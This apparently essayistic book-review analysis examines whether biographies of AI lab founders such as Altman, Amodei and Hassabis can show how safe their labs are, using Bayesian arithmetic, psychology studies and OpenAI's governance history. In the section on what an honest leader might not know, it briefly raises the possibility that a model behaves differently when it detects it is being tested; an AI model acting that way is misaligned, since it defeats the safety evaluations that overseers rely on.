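Readers who hold one founder responsible for a lab's actions will probably want to know what that founder will do next, and writers often answer by judging the founder's character. Cooperman (2025), in *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, begins with Altman fixing the family video recorder at three and learning to code at eight. She quotes his brother Jack's summary of his attitude, "I have to win, and I'm in charge of everything," then asks how power-hungry he is and whether the rush has cancelled his better instincts.

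Written out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The founder's early conduct shows a lasting trait, such as dishonesty or a sense of duty.
2. The trait explains what the founder later did at the lab.
3. What the founder does largely determines whether the lab's models are safe.
4. The lab is therefore safe, or unsafe, in this person's hands.

Writers can use a founder's character to reassure readers about safety as well as to alarm them. Mallaby asks whether Hassabis can be good, which matters to strangers only if his goodness affects what DeepMind builds. Hagey also assumes that a leader's morals affect the product when she replies to Altman that AI is a moral project.

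### From Loopt to OpenAI

Hagey draws her evidence about Altman from three workplaces. He left Stanford to found Loopt, a phone app that shared people's locations. The newsletter Transformer's *Book review* of *The Optimist* and *Empire of AI* reports that "much of the senior management" complained to Loopt's board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and that a dozen senior leaders later asked for a new chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, which covers the same two books, describes a milder complaint that he pursued his own ideas without telling his colleagues. His investors stayed loyal, and he sold Loopt for $43 million in 2012.

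At Y Combinator, the trouble was Altman's divided attention. He took over in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the next year while keeping the job. Jessica Livingston, who had set up Y Combinator with her husband, Paul Graham, was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time he was spending on OpenAI, and reportedly didn't speak to him for years. Some partners also thought he might have a conflict of interest because he used Y Combinator equity to attract people to OpenAI. The Economist writes that Livingston fired him. Y Combinator's leaders deny it and say they only asked him to choose between the two organisations, according to Gizmodo's summary of a 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*.

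Hagey reports that at OpenAI, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told the board member Helen Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 also complained that he had not been honest with them. Transformer finds the consistency of Altman's character over decades the most striking thing in the book, and praises Hagey for "connecting the dots between youthful fibs and trillion-dollar stakes".

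Some of the links drawn between Altman's past and his conduct at OpenAI are weak. In Hagey's account, Altman played up fears about location tracking to present Loopt as the careful company, and he offered to help lawmakers decide the rules. Transformer's reviewer sees a striking similarity to OpenAI's lobbying. But a company that tracks people's locations has to talk to lawmakers about privacy, and plenty of companies offer to help write the rules that will bind them. Another chief executive might well have done the same at both firms.

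The complaints about Altman's honesty are more consistent with each other, though people who know him disagree about the trait behind them. One Y Combinator partner, defending him, called him moral but "conflict avoidant" and said he sometimes moves so quickly that he breaks trust. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman used nearly the same term in an April 2026 post responding to the *New Yorker* investigation, writing that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse" and that it had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI. This explanation is kinder than calling him manipulative, so he has an obvious reason to prefer it. It is also hard to rule out, because someone who dreads arguments and someone who manipulates others may both tell two rivals that each has won.

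Whether a lab's chief executive avoids conflict or is manipulative could matter for safety. One who avoids conflict may give in to the safety researchers if they push harder than anyone else, while a manipulative one may tell them they have won and then change nothing. The difference matters less to a board, because it can't rely on what either kind of executive tells it.

### The king of the cannibals

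Graham's line about the island of cannibals comes from an essay of advice on raising money. Graham (2008) explains that investors like start-ups that seem able to succeed without them. He writes that when he and his colleagues predicted that a company would do well, the qualities they kept mentioning were toughness, adaptability and determination. He gives Altman as an example of a founder who has what it takes, then makes the joke about the island. Graham goes on to say that Altman persuaded investors his company would succeed with or without them, even though it was not profitable. He adds that he lacks Altman's deal-making ability.

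The remark began as praise for the self-reliance of Altman, then 23, from a man whose firm had funded him and who was trying to encourage other founders. Hagey's playful treatment, as Lanchester describes it, is closer to the original than Hao's sinister one. The Economist quotes the same line to illustrate Altman's people skills. Three writers can use the line as evidence of determination, charm or near-sociopathy, so it does little to establish which of these traits Altman has.

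But Hao's reading has some support. Graham said that Altman would rule the island, when he could have said only that Altman would survive there. Lanchester also quotes him as saying that "Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful", which is harder to take as a comment on fundraising. Even so, a talent for gaining power is an ability, and people use it in different ways. It evidently didn't frighten Graham, who chose Altman to run Y Combinator six years after the essay.

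Graham may not be the best judge of Altman's character. When the host of the podcast Conversations with Tyler asked him which areas of talent Livingston judged better than he did, he answered, "Practically everything to do with people." Livingston had known Altman since 2005 and helped hand him Y Combinator, but what he did with the job still surprised her. If she couldn't predict his conduct after knowing him for nine years, a reader can't expect to do it from one quotation. Yet Lanchester writes that by 2014 Altman was "king of the cannibal island", treating Graham's joke about fundraising as a prediction that came true.

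### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. What their departure shows about Altman depends on why they left. The Economist, drawing on Hagey and Hao, calls the episode "the divorce" and writes that Altman alienated some safety-focused researchers so much that they left. Lanchester attributes the departure to Amodei's doubts about whether Altman believed what he had said about safety, and adds that Musk and Ilya Sutskever fell out with Altman over the same question.

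A manager can alienate people who agree with him about everything important, and two honest people who like each other can disagree about how carefully to release a model. A story about a quarrel therefore counts against Altman's character in a way that one about a policy dispute need not, though the policy dispute may be more relevant to safety.

OpenAI gave neither explanation at the time. In December 2020 it announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and said it supported the move. Companies are usually polite about departures, so the announcement is poor evidence that nobody had quarrelled.

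Amodei's own account of leaving OpenAI leans toward policy. In November 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over the Microsoft deal or because OpenAI had begun to sell its work. He had helped to build GPT-3, the model it sold. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and he thought it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. This contradicts the simplest version of the story, in which idealists leave a company because it has started to make money. He was more personal in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, saying that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, because otherwise the people who advance its technology are contributing to something bad.

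On Amodei's account, the quarrel and the policy dispute are hard to separate. Researchers who think advanced AI is dangerous have to rely on their chief executive's promises about how the company will use it, and once they stop believing those promises, they have a disagreement about safety. But Amodei runs a competitor, and his account also justifies his company's existence, so it deserves the same skepticism as Altman's description of himself as conflict-averse.

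Other people who cared about safety chose to join or stay at OpenAI. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, joined in January 2021, as Amodei's group was leaving, and Sutskever stayed for three more years. Both left in May 2024, and Leike publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products. Amodei may have seen the problem first, or OpenAI may have changed after he left. The first explanation makes a better story because it turns the 2020 departures into a warning.

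### Personality, situation and hindsight

People tend to explain others' behaviour by personality and to underrate the influence of the situation. In a 1967 study, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers thought of him. Even students who knew that the writers had been assigned a side rated those who wrote for Castro as more favourable to him than those who wrote against him. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

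Altman's jobs put similar pressures on him. A founder raising money has to sound more certain to investors, recruits and staff than the facts allow, and OpenAI was short of money for most of its early life. Altman himself appeals to circumstances, calling himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". Conflict over a founder's job is also common. Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School studied 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders had stopped being chief executive within three years, and most founders who step down do so under pressure. It is probably much rarer for a founder's own managers to complain that he says untrue things, though nobody seems to have counted such complaints.

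Honesty varies within a person more than biographies suggest. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in class, at games and at home. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.23, so a child who copied answers might well be honest about money. A correlation of 0 would mean that a child's result on one test didn't help predict the next, and 1 would mean perfect prediction.

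Averages over several tests were much more reliable. If single tests correlate with each other at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n tests as nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With nine tests and r = 0.23, that is (9 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23), or 0.73. A record that covers several workplaces is thus far better evidence of a trait than a single vivid scene, which favours Hagey's method over Cooperman's scene with the video recorder. But Hartshorne and May also recorded the times when children behaved honestly, whereas a biographer who knows what happened in November 2023 will naturally look for earlier events that resemble it.

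Knowing the ending also changes which details seem important. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group thought the ending it had heard was more likely, and picked out different facts in the same description as relevant. Altman told Hagey that as a child he had thought computers would someday learn to think, but he was already the head of OpenAI when he told her this, and many children who thought the same went into other work. Ian Haworth, reviewing her book in the Washington Free Beacon, complains of clichéd anecdotes about "supposedly pivotal experiences with computers". He also points out that qualities other reviewers find unusual in Altman, such as being short, Jewish or gay, are unremarkable among the leaders of Silicon Valley.

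Hindsight can affect recent evidence too. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. A chief executive might reasonably not tell the board about what the company expected to be a low-key trial, but the omission sounds damning now that ChatGPT is famous.

Bethany McLean, who co-wrote a book about Enron's collapse, warns about a different error in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2015* (2015). She writes that accounts of what makes executives successful often suffer from "sampling on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. One of her examples is Jim Balsillie, who co-ran the company that made the BlackBerry. His tactics often bordered on the dishonest and he abused his staff, yet the company reached almost $20 billion in revenue before it collapsed. Another is Marissa Mayer of Yahoo. Her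 biographer, Nicholas Carlson, called her dismissive, self-promoting and clueless about hurting people, then conceded that many of the industry's most successful executives were too. McLean concludes that such traits don't predict anything by themselves, or at least not immediately.

To test whether deceitful founders run less safe labs, a researcher would have to compare their labs with those of scrupulous founders and dull ones, including labs that failed before anyone wrote about them. Too few companies build the most capable models for any biographer to make that comparison well. Someone could still compare founders in other dangerous industries, but the AI biographies mostly compare Altman with Jobs.

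### How much an anecdote is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far an anecdote should change a reader's view of a founder. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of founders are habitual deceivers, and that 90 percent of deceivers and 60 percent of other founders have told investors and staff different things. A biographer reports that one founder did this. Among 1,000 founders, 180 of the 200 deceivers and 480 of the other 800 would fit the anecdote. The report therefore raises the probability that this founder is a habitual deceiver only from 20 percent to 27 percent (180 of 660), because most other founders fit the anecdote too.

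Stronger evidence raises the probability quickly. If the chance that a founder is a deceiver again starts at 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. Two findings by a reporter, each three times as likely if the founder is a deceiver as if not, would each triple the odds, raising them to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. This works only if the findings are independent, meaning that the first doesn't make the second more likely among deceivers or among other founders. If the second is another author's retelling of the first, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43 percent.

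Selection can also make strong evidence very weak. Suppose a biographer looks into 20 separate episodes, each with a 30 percent chance of looking suspicious if the founder is a deceiver and a 10 percent chance if not. If one episode chosen at random looked suspicious, the odds that the founder is a deceiver would triple. But with 20 to choose from, the biographer will find at least one suspicious episode for 99.9 percent of deceivers and 88 percent of other founders. A reader who learns only that such an episode exists should raise the probability that the founder is a deceiver only from 20 percent to 22.

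| What the reader learns (invented figures) | Belief that the founder is a deceiver |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| An anecdote true of 90% of deceivers and 60% of others | 27% |
| Two independent findings, each three times likelier for deceivers | 69% |
| One such finding, told twice | 43% |
| At least one of 20 episodes looks suspicious | 22% |
| Exactly two of 20 episodes look suspicious | 2% |
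| Exactly six of 20 episodes look suspicious | 84% |

If two of a founder's 20 known episodes are bad, the full record should make the reader trust the founder more than before learning of it, but a biographer could write a gripping chapter about either bad one. Biographies rarely give the total number of episodes, which would be hard to compile and dull to read.

### Witnesses who agree

Hagey's case is stronger than an argument from one anecdote. The Loopt managers, the founders of Y Combinator and the OpenAI executives were largely different people who dealt with Altman years apart and seem to have reached their views separately. According to Quartz, the press did not report that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator until after OpenAI's board fired him, so Murati and Sutskever were probably not fitting their complaints to a published pattern. The Loopt managers went to their board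 while they still worked there, long before the events at OpenAI, so hindsight can't explain why they went, though it may affect how they describe it now.

Later testimony is less independent. By 2024 Toner was citing Loopt and Y Combinator as earlier cases of the same problem, so listeners could no longer separate what she had seen from what she had read. Transformer's reviewer writes that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, but Hao and Hagey were reporting on the same events and probably heard from some of the same people. Their agreement is good evidence that they reported accurately, but it adds less evidence about Altman than two independent accounts would. On the whole, the record supports the claim that colleagues in several places found Altman's word unreliable, but it gives much weaker support to any particular explanation of why.

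Judging the safety of OpenAI's models from Altman's character takes a further step. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi reads Hagey's reporting as showing that the board acted on ordinary misbehaviour by a chief executive. If so, much of the pattern is evidence only that Altman was a difficult boss. But some of the alleged untruths concerned safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Hagey's book, includes a dispute from the winter of 2022 over what Altman had told the board about the joint safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. The *New Yorker* investigation, as Gizmodo summarises it, describes a document of about seventy pages that accused him of lying about internal safety protocols, among other things. A company's safety rules work only if people report honestly to those who enforce them, so such lies would directly weaken the rules.

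How much damage a deceptive founder can do depends on the lab. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab has a 30 percent chance of releasing a seriously unsafe model under a deceiver and a 20 percent chance under anyone else. Becoming 69 percent sure that the founder is a deceiver, up from 20 percent, then raises the estimated chance of an unsafe release only from 22 to 27 percent. If the chance under a deceiver is 60 percent instead of 30, the same change in belief raises the estimate from 28 to 48 percent. The gap between the risk under a deceiver and the risk under anyone else matters as much as anything in the founder's past, and a biographer can't find it by interviewing childhood friends. It depends on whether the board can overrule the founder, whether staff can stop a release, and what the law requires.

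The best reason to consider a founder's character when judging safety is that very few people make the decisions. Digitopoly's *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* calls it a frightening fact that the preferences of a small number of decision-makers shape choices about safety, and predicts that readers will be incredulous. If nobody can stop those few people, their characters matter a great deal and biographers are right to study them. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks if readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon attack.

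Marcus would not trust Altman with this much power, but most people would probably say the same about a chief executive they admired. Marcus proposes outside review, which would be useful whoever was in charge. Altman expressed a similar worry in 2016, when, as Cooperman quotes him, he said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to The Decoder, he wrote in April 2026 that no small group of companies should control AI. When power is this concentrated, there is good reason to read about the people who hold it, but it is more important to give others the authority to check them.

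Google and OpenAI faced similar conflicts between their missions and their public obligations, and the Digitopoly reviewer thinks neither comes out looking better than the other. This is awkward for anyone who expects the more admirable founder to run the better lab. It is one reader's impression of one book, but Mallaby admires Hassabis, so his portrait might have been expected to favour Google.

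### What an honest leader might not know

Suppose a lab's chief executive, whom everybody trusts with good reason, truthfully tells the board that the company tested its new model and found nothing dangerous. The board now knows what the tests found, but not whether they would have detected a danger if there were one.

Cooperman describes the lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. A dishonest executive could have hidden that weakness, but even an honest one could not have disclosed it until somebody had tested the model in conversations as long as those of its most dependent users.

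Her honesty wouldn't settle other questions either, such as how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave, or whether it behaves differently when it can detect a test. The board would need the test methods and results to answer these questions, and someone outside the company to try to reproduce the results.

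## Rise, fall and lost ideals

Founder books usually end with a fall. Uber's investors forced out Travis Kalanick, Adam Neumann left WeWork after its stock-market listing failed, and a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of fraud. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei still run their labs, which keep growing, and nobody knows whether the labs' safety tests are missing a serious danger. Writers have to end books about them without knowing the outcome, so they need a different plot.

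### From a list of events to a plot

In *Metahistory*, Hayden White (1973) described how historians turn a chronicle, a list of events in order of time, into a story. A chronicle has no real beginning or end, because it starts and stops where the chronicler does. Historians make it a story by treating some events as openings, some as transitions and some as endings. The same event, such as the death of a king, can open one history, close another and be a transition in a third.

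In a further step that White calls emplotment, historians give the events a meaning by making them into a recognisable kind of story. White borrowed four kinds from the literary critic Northrop Frye, and OpenAI's 2019 decision to create a for-profit subsidiary would mean something different in each.

| Plot | Its course, in White's account | The 2019 subsidiary in such a story |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | A hero triumphs over the world, and good over evil | The founders find the money to finish their quest |
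| Tragedy | The hero falls, and onlookers learn a law that nobody can change | A charity discovers that advanced AI needs investors |
| Comedy | Opposed forces make peace, at least for a time | Charity and business agree to share the proceeds |
| Satire | People remain captives of the world they hoped to master | The company that promised to be different turns out like the rest |

All four versions use the same fact, so that fact alone is not enough to choose between them. White declined to say which historians' accounts were more correct and thought new evidence could not refute the classic ones.

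Levisohn (2002), in *Stories about Stories about History*, objects that evidence matters more than this. White conceded that a historian can "misfire", since nobody would accept President Kennedy's life as a comedy. Levisohn points out that the assassination rules out comedy only for people who believe that an early, violent death is a misfortune. Such beliefs connect facts to plots, and readers can question them. Anyone who presents the 2019 decision as a fall has to believe that OpenAI would have been safer without investors, and evidence can support or undermine that belief.

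Levisohn also doubts that historians invent their plots from nothing. They adapt existing accounts, both scholarly and popular. For someone writing about an AI lab, those accounts include *Steve Jobs* and *Bad Blood*.

### How the press rewrites a founder

Business journalists have to change the story they tell when a company's fortunes change. Chen and Meindl (1991), in *The Construction of Leadership Images in the Popular Press*, studied how they did this with Donald Burr, the founder of People Express. Burr's low-fare American airline began flying in 1981, expanded very quickly and lost so much money that he agreed to sell it to a competitor in 1986. Chen and Meindl analysed the descriptions and metaphors that the popular press used for Burr over this period, and found that journalists rebuilt his image to account for the failure while keeping it consistent with earlier coverage.

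A founder story can keep a trait but judge it differently, so that boldness becomes recklessness. Later uses of Paul Graham's joke about the island of cannibals show that Altman's reputation has changed in much the same way, without any business failure. Readers who know only the sinister version of the joke may conclude that the flaw was always visible.

Later research describes a similar habit in coverage of other executives. In the Academy of Management's *Risks and Rewards of CEOs Getting Typecast*, Tim Pollock of the University of Tennessee distinguishes celebrity chief executives who are creators, such as Jobs and Zuckerberg, from rebels who defy convention. The press treats these executives as heroes while they succeed and fit their type, but can make them villains if they fail or stop fitting it.

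Some of these falls really are caused by the person's own behaviour. In *Cover Curse*, Sara Silver cites behavioural finance research showing that fame distracts chief executives, who become television pundits and join other companies' boards. Hubris also makes them expect too much from mergers. Silver compares them with athletes who decline after appearing on the cover of *Sports Illustrated*.

The comparison suggests another explanation, which is that editors choose people for covers after unusually good years. If the correlation between one year's results and the next year's is 0.5, a company that did two standard deviations better than average this year will, on average, do only one standard deviation better next year (0.5 × 2). Its founder could behave the same way in both years and still seem to have lost their talent.

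### Hubris that pays

In The Nation's *Silicon Valley Founders Are Not the Protagonists of Reality*, Malcolm Harris responded to the three 2022 television series about Holmes, Kalanick and Neumann by asking why two of these supposedly tragic figures were still billionaires. He argued that investors wanted the excess. Founders could raise the next round without matching income, as long as they spent the previous round and told a good story about where the money went. Uber and WeWork both had more cautious co-founders, who ended up as sidekicks.

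Harris gives a structural explanation even for Masayoshi Son's faith in Neumann, which Jesse Barron had attributed to a feeling about him. Son had agreed to invest $60 billion of oil money from the Gulf and needed places to put it. The explanations are compatible, since the pressure to invest may explain how much Son spent and the feeling may explain why he chose Neumann. Kalanick told the journalist Brad Stone that he had not wanted to raise so much so quickly, but thought that if he refused the money, Uber's competitor Lyft would take it, grow faster and put him out of business.

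Such founders are a reasonable bet for venture capitalists. Mike Isaac, who wrote *Super Pumped*, explains in The Ringer's *Welcome to the Age of Peak Tech TV* that an investor may lose 99 times out of a hundred and recover everything on the last try. If an investor gives $1 million to each of 100 bold founders, and each has a 1 percent chance of returning $150 million, then on average one succeeds and $100 million becomes $150 million. A scriptwriter could blame any of the 99 failures on the founder's pride, but backing all 100 was still a good decision.

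White mentions "What goes up must come down" as an example of the banal laws that historians rely on without stating. Harris thinks recent business history contradicts it. Jeff Bezos and Son were among the biggest losers when the dot-com bubble burst, and investors who then decided to avoid arrogant founders who spent heavily missed two decades of gains. In White's account of tragedy, the hero's fall teaches the audience something true about the world, but these three series would have misled an investor who swore off hubris after watching them.

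Harris's evidence about the founders is thin. Three people picked by television producers can't show how most disgraced founders end up, and someone who keeps a fortune but loses a company may still have suffered a real fall. But these examples probably favor the theory of hubris more than Harris's view. The Ringer describes Kalanick and Neumann as rare cases of founders who lost control of successful companies. Harris also guessed that screenwriters were already plotting Musk's downfall. By 2026, as the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby notes, Musk had merged his AI company into a conglomerate worth a trillion dollars.

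### Ideals lost to money

A rise-and-fall story can be about a company that loses its ideals while its founder gets richer. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, used this plot in court in April 2026, when he told a jury that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity".

The history is more complicated than that accusation suggests. OpenAI applied for tax exemption as a nonprofit in 2016. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its stated goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Musk gave about $38 million before he left. The for-profit subsidiary OpenAI created in 2019 stayed under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of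 California and Delaware.

In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to reports collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

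Musk asked the court for $134 billion and for OpenAI's return to nonprofit status (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He testified that OpenAI had used his donations to create a for-profit company worth $800 billion. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict alone doesn't show that OpenAI kept its ideals, because plaintiffs lose for many reasons.

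Three weeks later, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing (AP, 2026). Altman marked the filing with a long post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). People who believe OpenAI has lost its ideals will call that hypocrisy, while Altman can say that his ideals haven't changed.

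In this plot, OpenAI was safe while it was a poor charity, and each new investor made it less safe. Some evidence fits. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team that May, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. The broken promise is better evidence of decline than any change in legal structure, because it concerned safety directly and was specific enough to check.

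Lévesque argues more broadly that AI labs need enormous sums and raise them from people who expect a return. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all "move to the beat of the market" in the end, and put finance ahead of mission when the two conflict.

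If Lévesque is right, the story of OpenAI's fall loses much of its point. Google has always been an ordinary for-profit company, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate trust that is supposed to protect its mission. If all three companies behave alike despite starting with different structures, there is little reason to think that OpenAI acts as it does because it abandoned its original one. But the claim that finance wins *any* conflict is too strong. Anthropic held back its chatbot until ChatGPT had shown how much it might lose by waiting, so its restraint seems to have weakened under competition.

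#### How innocent was OpenAI at the start?

The story that a lab lost its ideals is true only if its people once held them. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that the "open" in the name meant sharing the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in a 2024 post to defend itself against Musk, and it chose which emails to release, but the exchange still shows that at least one famous ideal, openness, had private limits almost from the start. According to the same post, Musk wanted majority ownership and the job of chief executive when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017.

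The founders may well have been sincere about safety while planning to keep their research secret. Some people in the field think publishing powerful methods is dangerous. On that view, the retreat from openness was a safety measure, although it also served the company's commercial interests.

The founders' plan might not have worked even if everybody had meant it. OpenAI launched with $1 billion in announced pledges, but by its own count the nonprofit received about $135 million in donations. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, according to figures Lévesque cites, or nearly 800 times what Musk gave. A donor-funded OpenAI could have kept its structure and studied safety on smaller models, as universities do. But it could hardly have built the most capable models, and other companies would probably have built them anyway. A writer who mourns the nonprofit should say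 whether that outcome would have been better. It might have been, since OpenAI's success drew others into the race, but a story of lost ideals makes it easy to assume so without arguing for it.

The early promises were also loosely worded. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to later agreements, suggesting only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could therefore keep competing without breaking the promise, as long as it doubted that any competitor was close enough or careful enough.

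#### A charity with $167 billion

The nonprofit still exists, so its story is not simply one of loss. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring, points to a special class of shares, Class N, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). These shares let the foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole 26 percent stake. A summary of the issue on the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026) adds that the foundation has the final say on safety and security decisions. It also says that the foundation must put its charitable mission ahead of the share price, which could worry investors.

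A tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted by Slashdot valued the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it owned. The foundation began the year with only about $14 million on hand and can't easily spend shares in a private company, which helps explain the low ratio.

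A charity still has the legal power to govern OpenAI, but it is harder to tell whether the charity would use that power against the company's financial interest. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, and directors are unlikely to overrule their own decisions. Calling OpenAI a nonprofit, or saying it stopped being one, doesn't establish how much control anyone has over a risky release.

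### The scientist overtaken by his discovery

The story of ideals lost to money doesn't fit Hassabis well, because he never presented DeepMind as a charity. Readers of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* compare Hassabis to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later spoke of their dangers. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* makes the comparison in its title. The LessWrong *Book review* says Mallaby hints at Oppenheimer as a role model for Hassabis, though he seems to think it is much too late for that.

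Some of the comparison comes from Hassabis's own plans. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to focus on building safe superintelligence. Mallaby likens this partly to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The idea was that a single team with no competitors could take its time.

Mallaby also retells a conversation at the Royal Society in which Geoffrey Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, reviewing the book for The Wire, connect this with Oppenheimer's remark that scientists pursue whatever is "technically sweet". The confession is Hinton's, however,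 and a reader should be careful about attributing it to Hassabis. Hassabis does describe the pull of discovery, telling Mallaby that at his desk at two in the morning he feels reality "screaming" at him.

#### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

The better evidence for an Oppenheimer plot is DeepMind's attempts to put its work under oversight that Google didn't control. The founders began these attempts before the sale. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google did not say who sat on the board.

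In an early experiment that backfired, DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong *Book review* quotes it, the two men used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross Hassabis. Both later gave money to OpenAI. Mallaby writes that for people who believed in a single careful team, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall", with a serpent in the garden.

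DeepMind's leaders then sought a separate legal structure. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, was the most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, though the LessWrong reviewer thinks he lacked the political skill to get one. Parmy Olson, who later wrote *Supremacy*, reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had considered a form of company that nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google had ended the years-long negotiations that spring, and a board of mostly Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

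DeepMind had already tried a smaller scheme in 2016, when it appointed an independent panel to review its health business. The panel published annual reports and closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the business. The Wire lists the panel among the failures that Mallaby documents, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and Hassabis's unfulfilled hope for an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hassabis now says he will try to be in the room when people make the important decisions.

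#### A warning ignored

In this kind of story, safety appears as a warning that the world ignored. According to RealClearBooks, Mallaby concludes that competition swept aside "voices, systems, and personal commitments about safety", above all the warnings about human extinction.

The negotiations are good evidence that DeepMind's founders meant what they said. They asked for limits on their own technology years before they had anything close to AGI, and they kept asking after Google had paid them. A company that only wanted a good reputation could have stopped at a mission statement. But independence from Google would also have given the founders more power over their laboratory.

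The tragic version tends to blur the difference between independence and oversight. A DeepMind free of Google would have escaped one company's commercial pressure, but the power to stop Hassabis from running a dangerous project would have depended on who sat on the new board, what they could see and whether they could overrule him. The single team he hoped for has the same difficulty. Mallaby's image of Eden makes sense only to someone who already trusts the team's members. They would have had less reason to hurry, but no competitor could have exposed their mistakes, and the public would have had to trust them.

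The plans also failed for ordinary reasons. DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook was offering more money than Google. Afterwards Google owned the company and paid for its computers, and Hassabis had little to threaten except leaving. The meeting at SpaceX failed because DeepMind showed its plans to people who were free to compete with it, a conflict of interest that a lawyer could have spotted. A reader who sees only tragedy won't ask about better contracts, which might not have saved the scheme but would have been worth trying.

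Another difference that affects the blame is that the American government employed Oppenheimer and decided how to use the bomb. Some scientists on the project warned against dropping it on a city without notice, but the officials with final authority ignored them. Hassabis has warned about AI while running one of the laboratories that went ahead, so if he is the hero of a tragedy about ignored warnings, the people who ignored them include some of his own employees. He could not have stopped OpenAI or overruled Google, but he could have slowed his own work or resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat quietly did from the Manhattan Project in 1944.

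White writes that tragedies end with people resigning themselves to conditions they can't change. Mallaby's inclination to see the race as inevitable closely fits that description, as does Hassabis's settling for being in the room. But a writer who starts from Los Alamos could also draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. The LessWrong reviewer points out that hostile governments agreed to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and so sees no reason to assume that rivalry with China made a race between American companies unavoidable.

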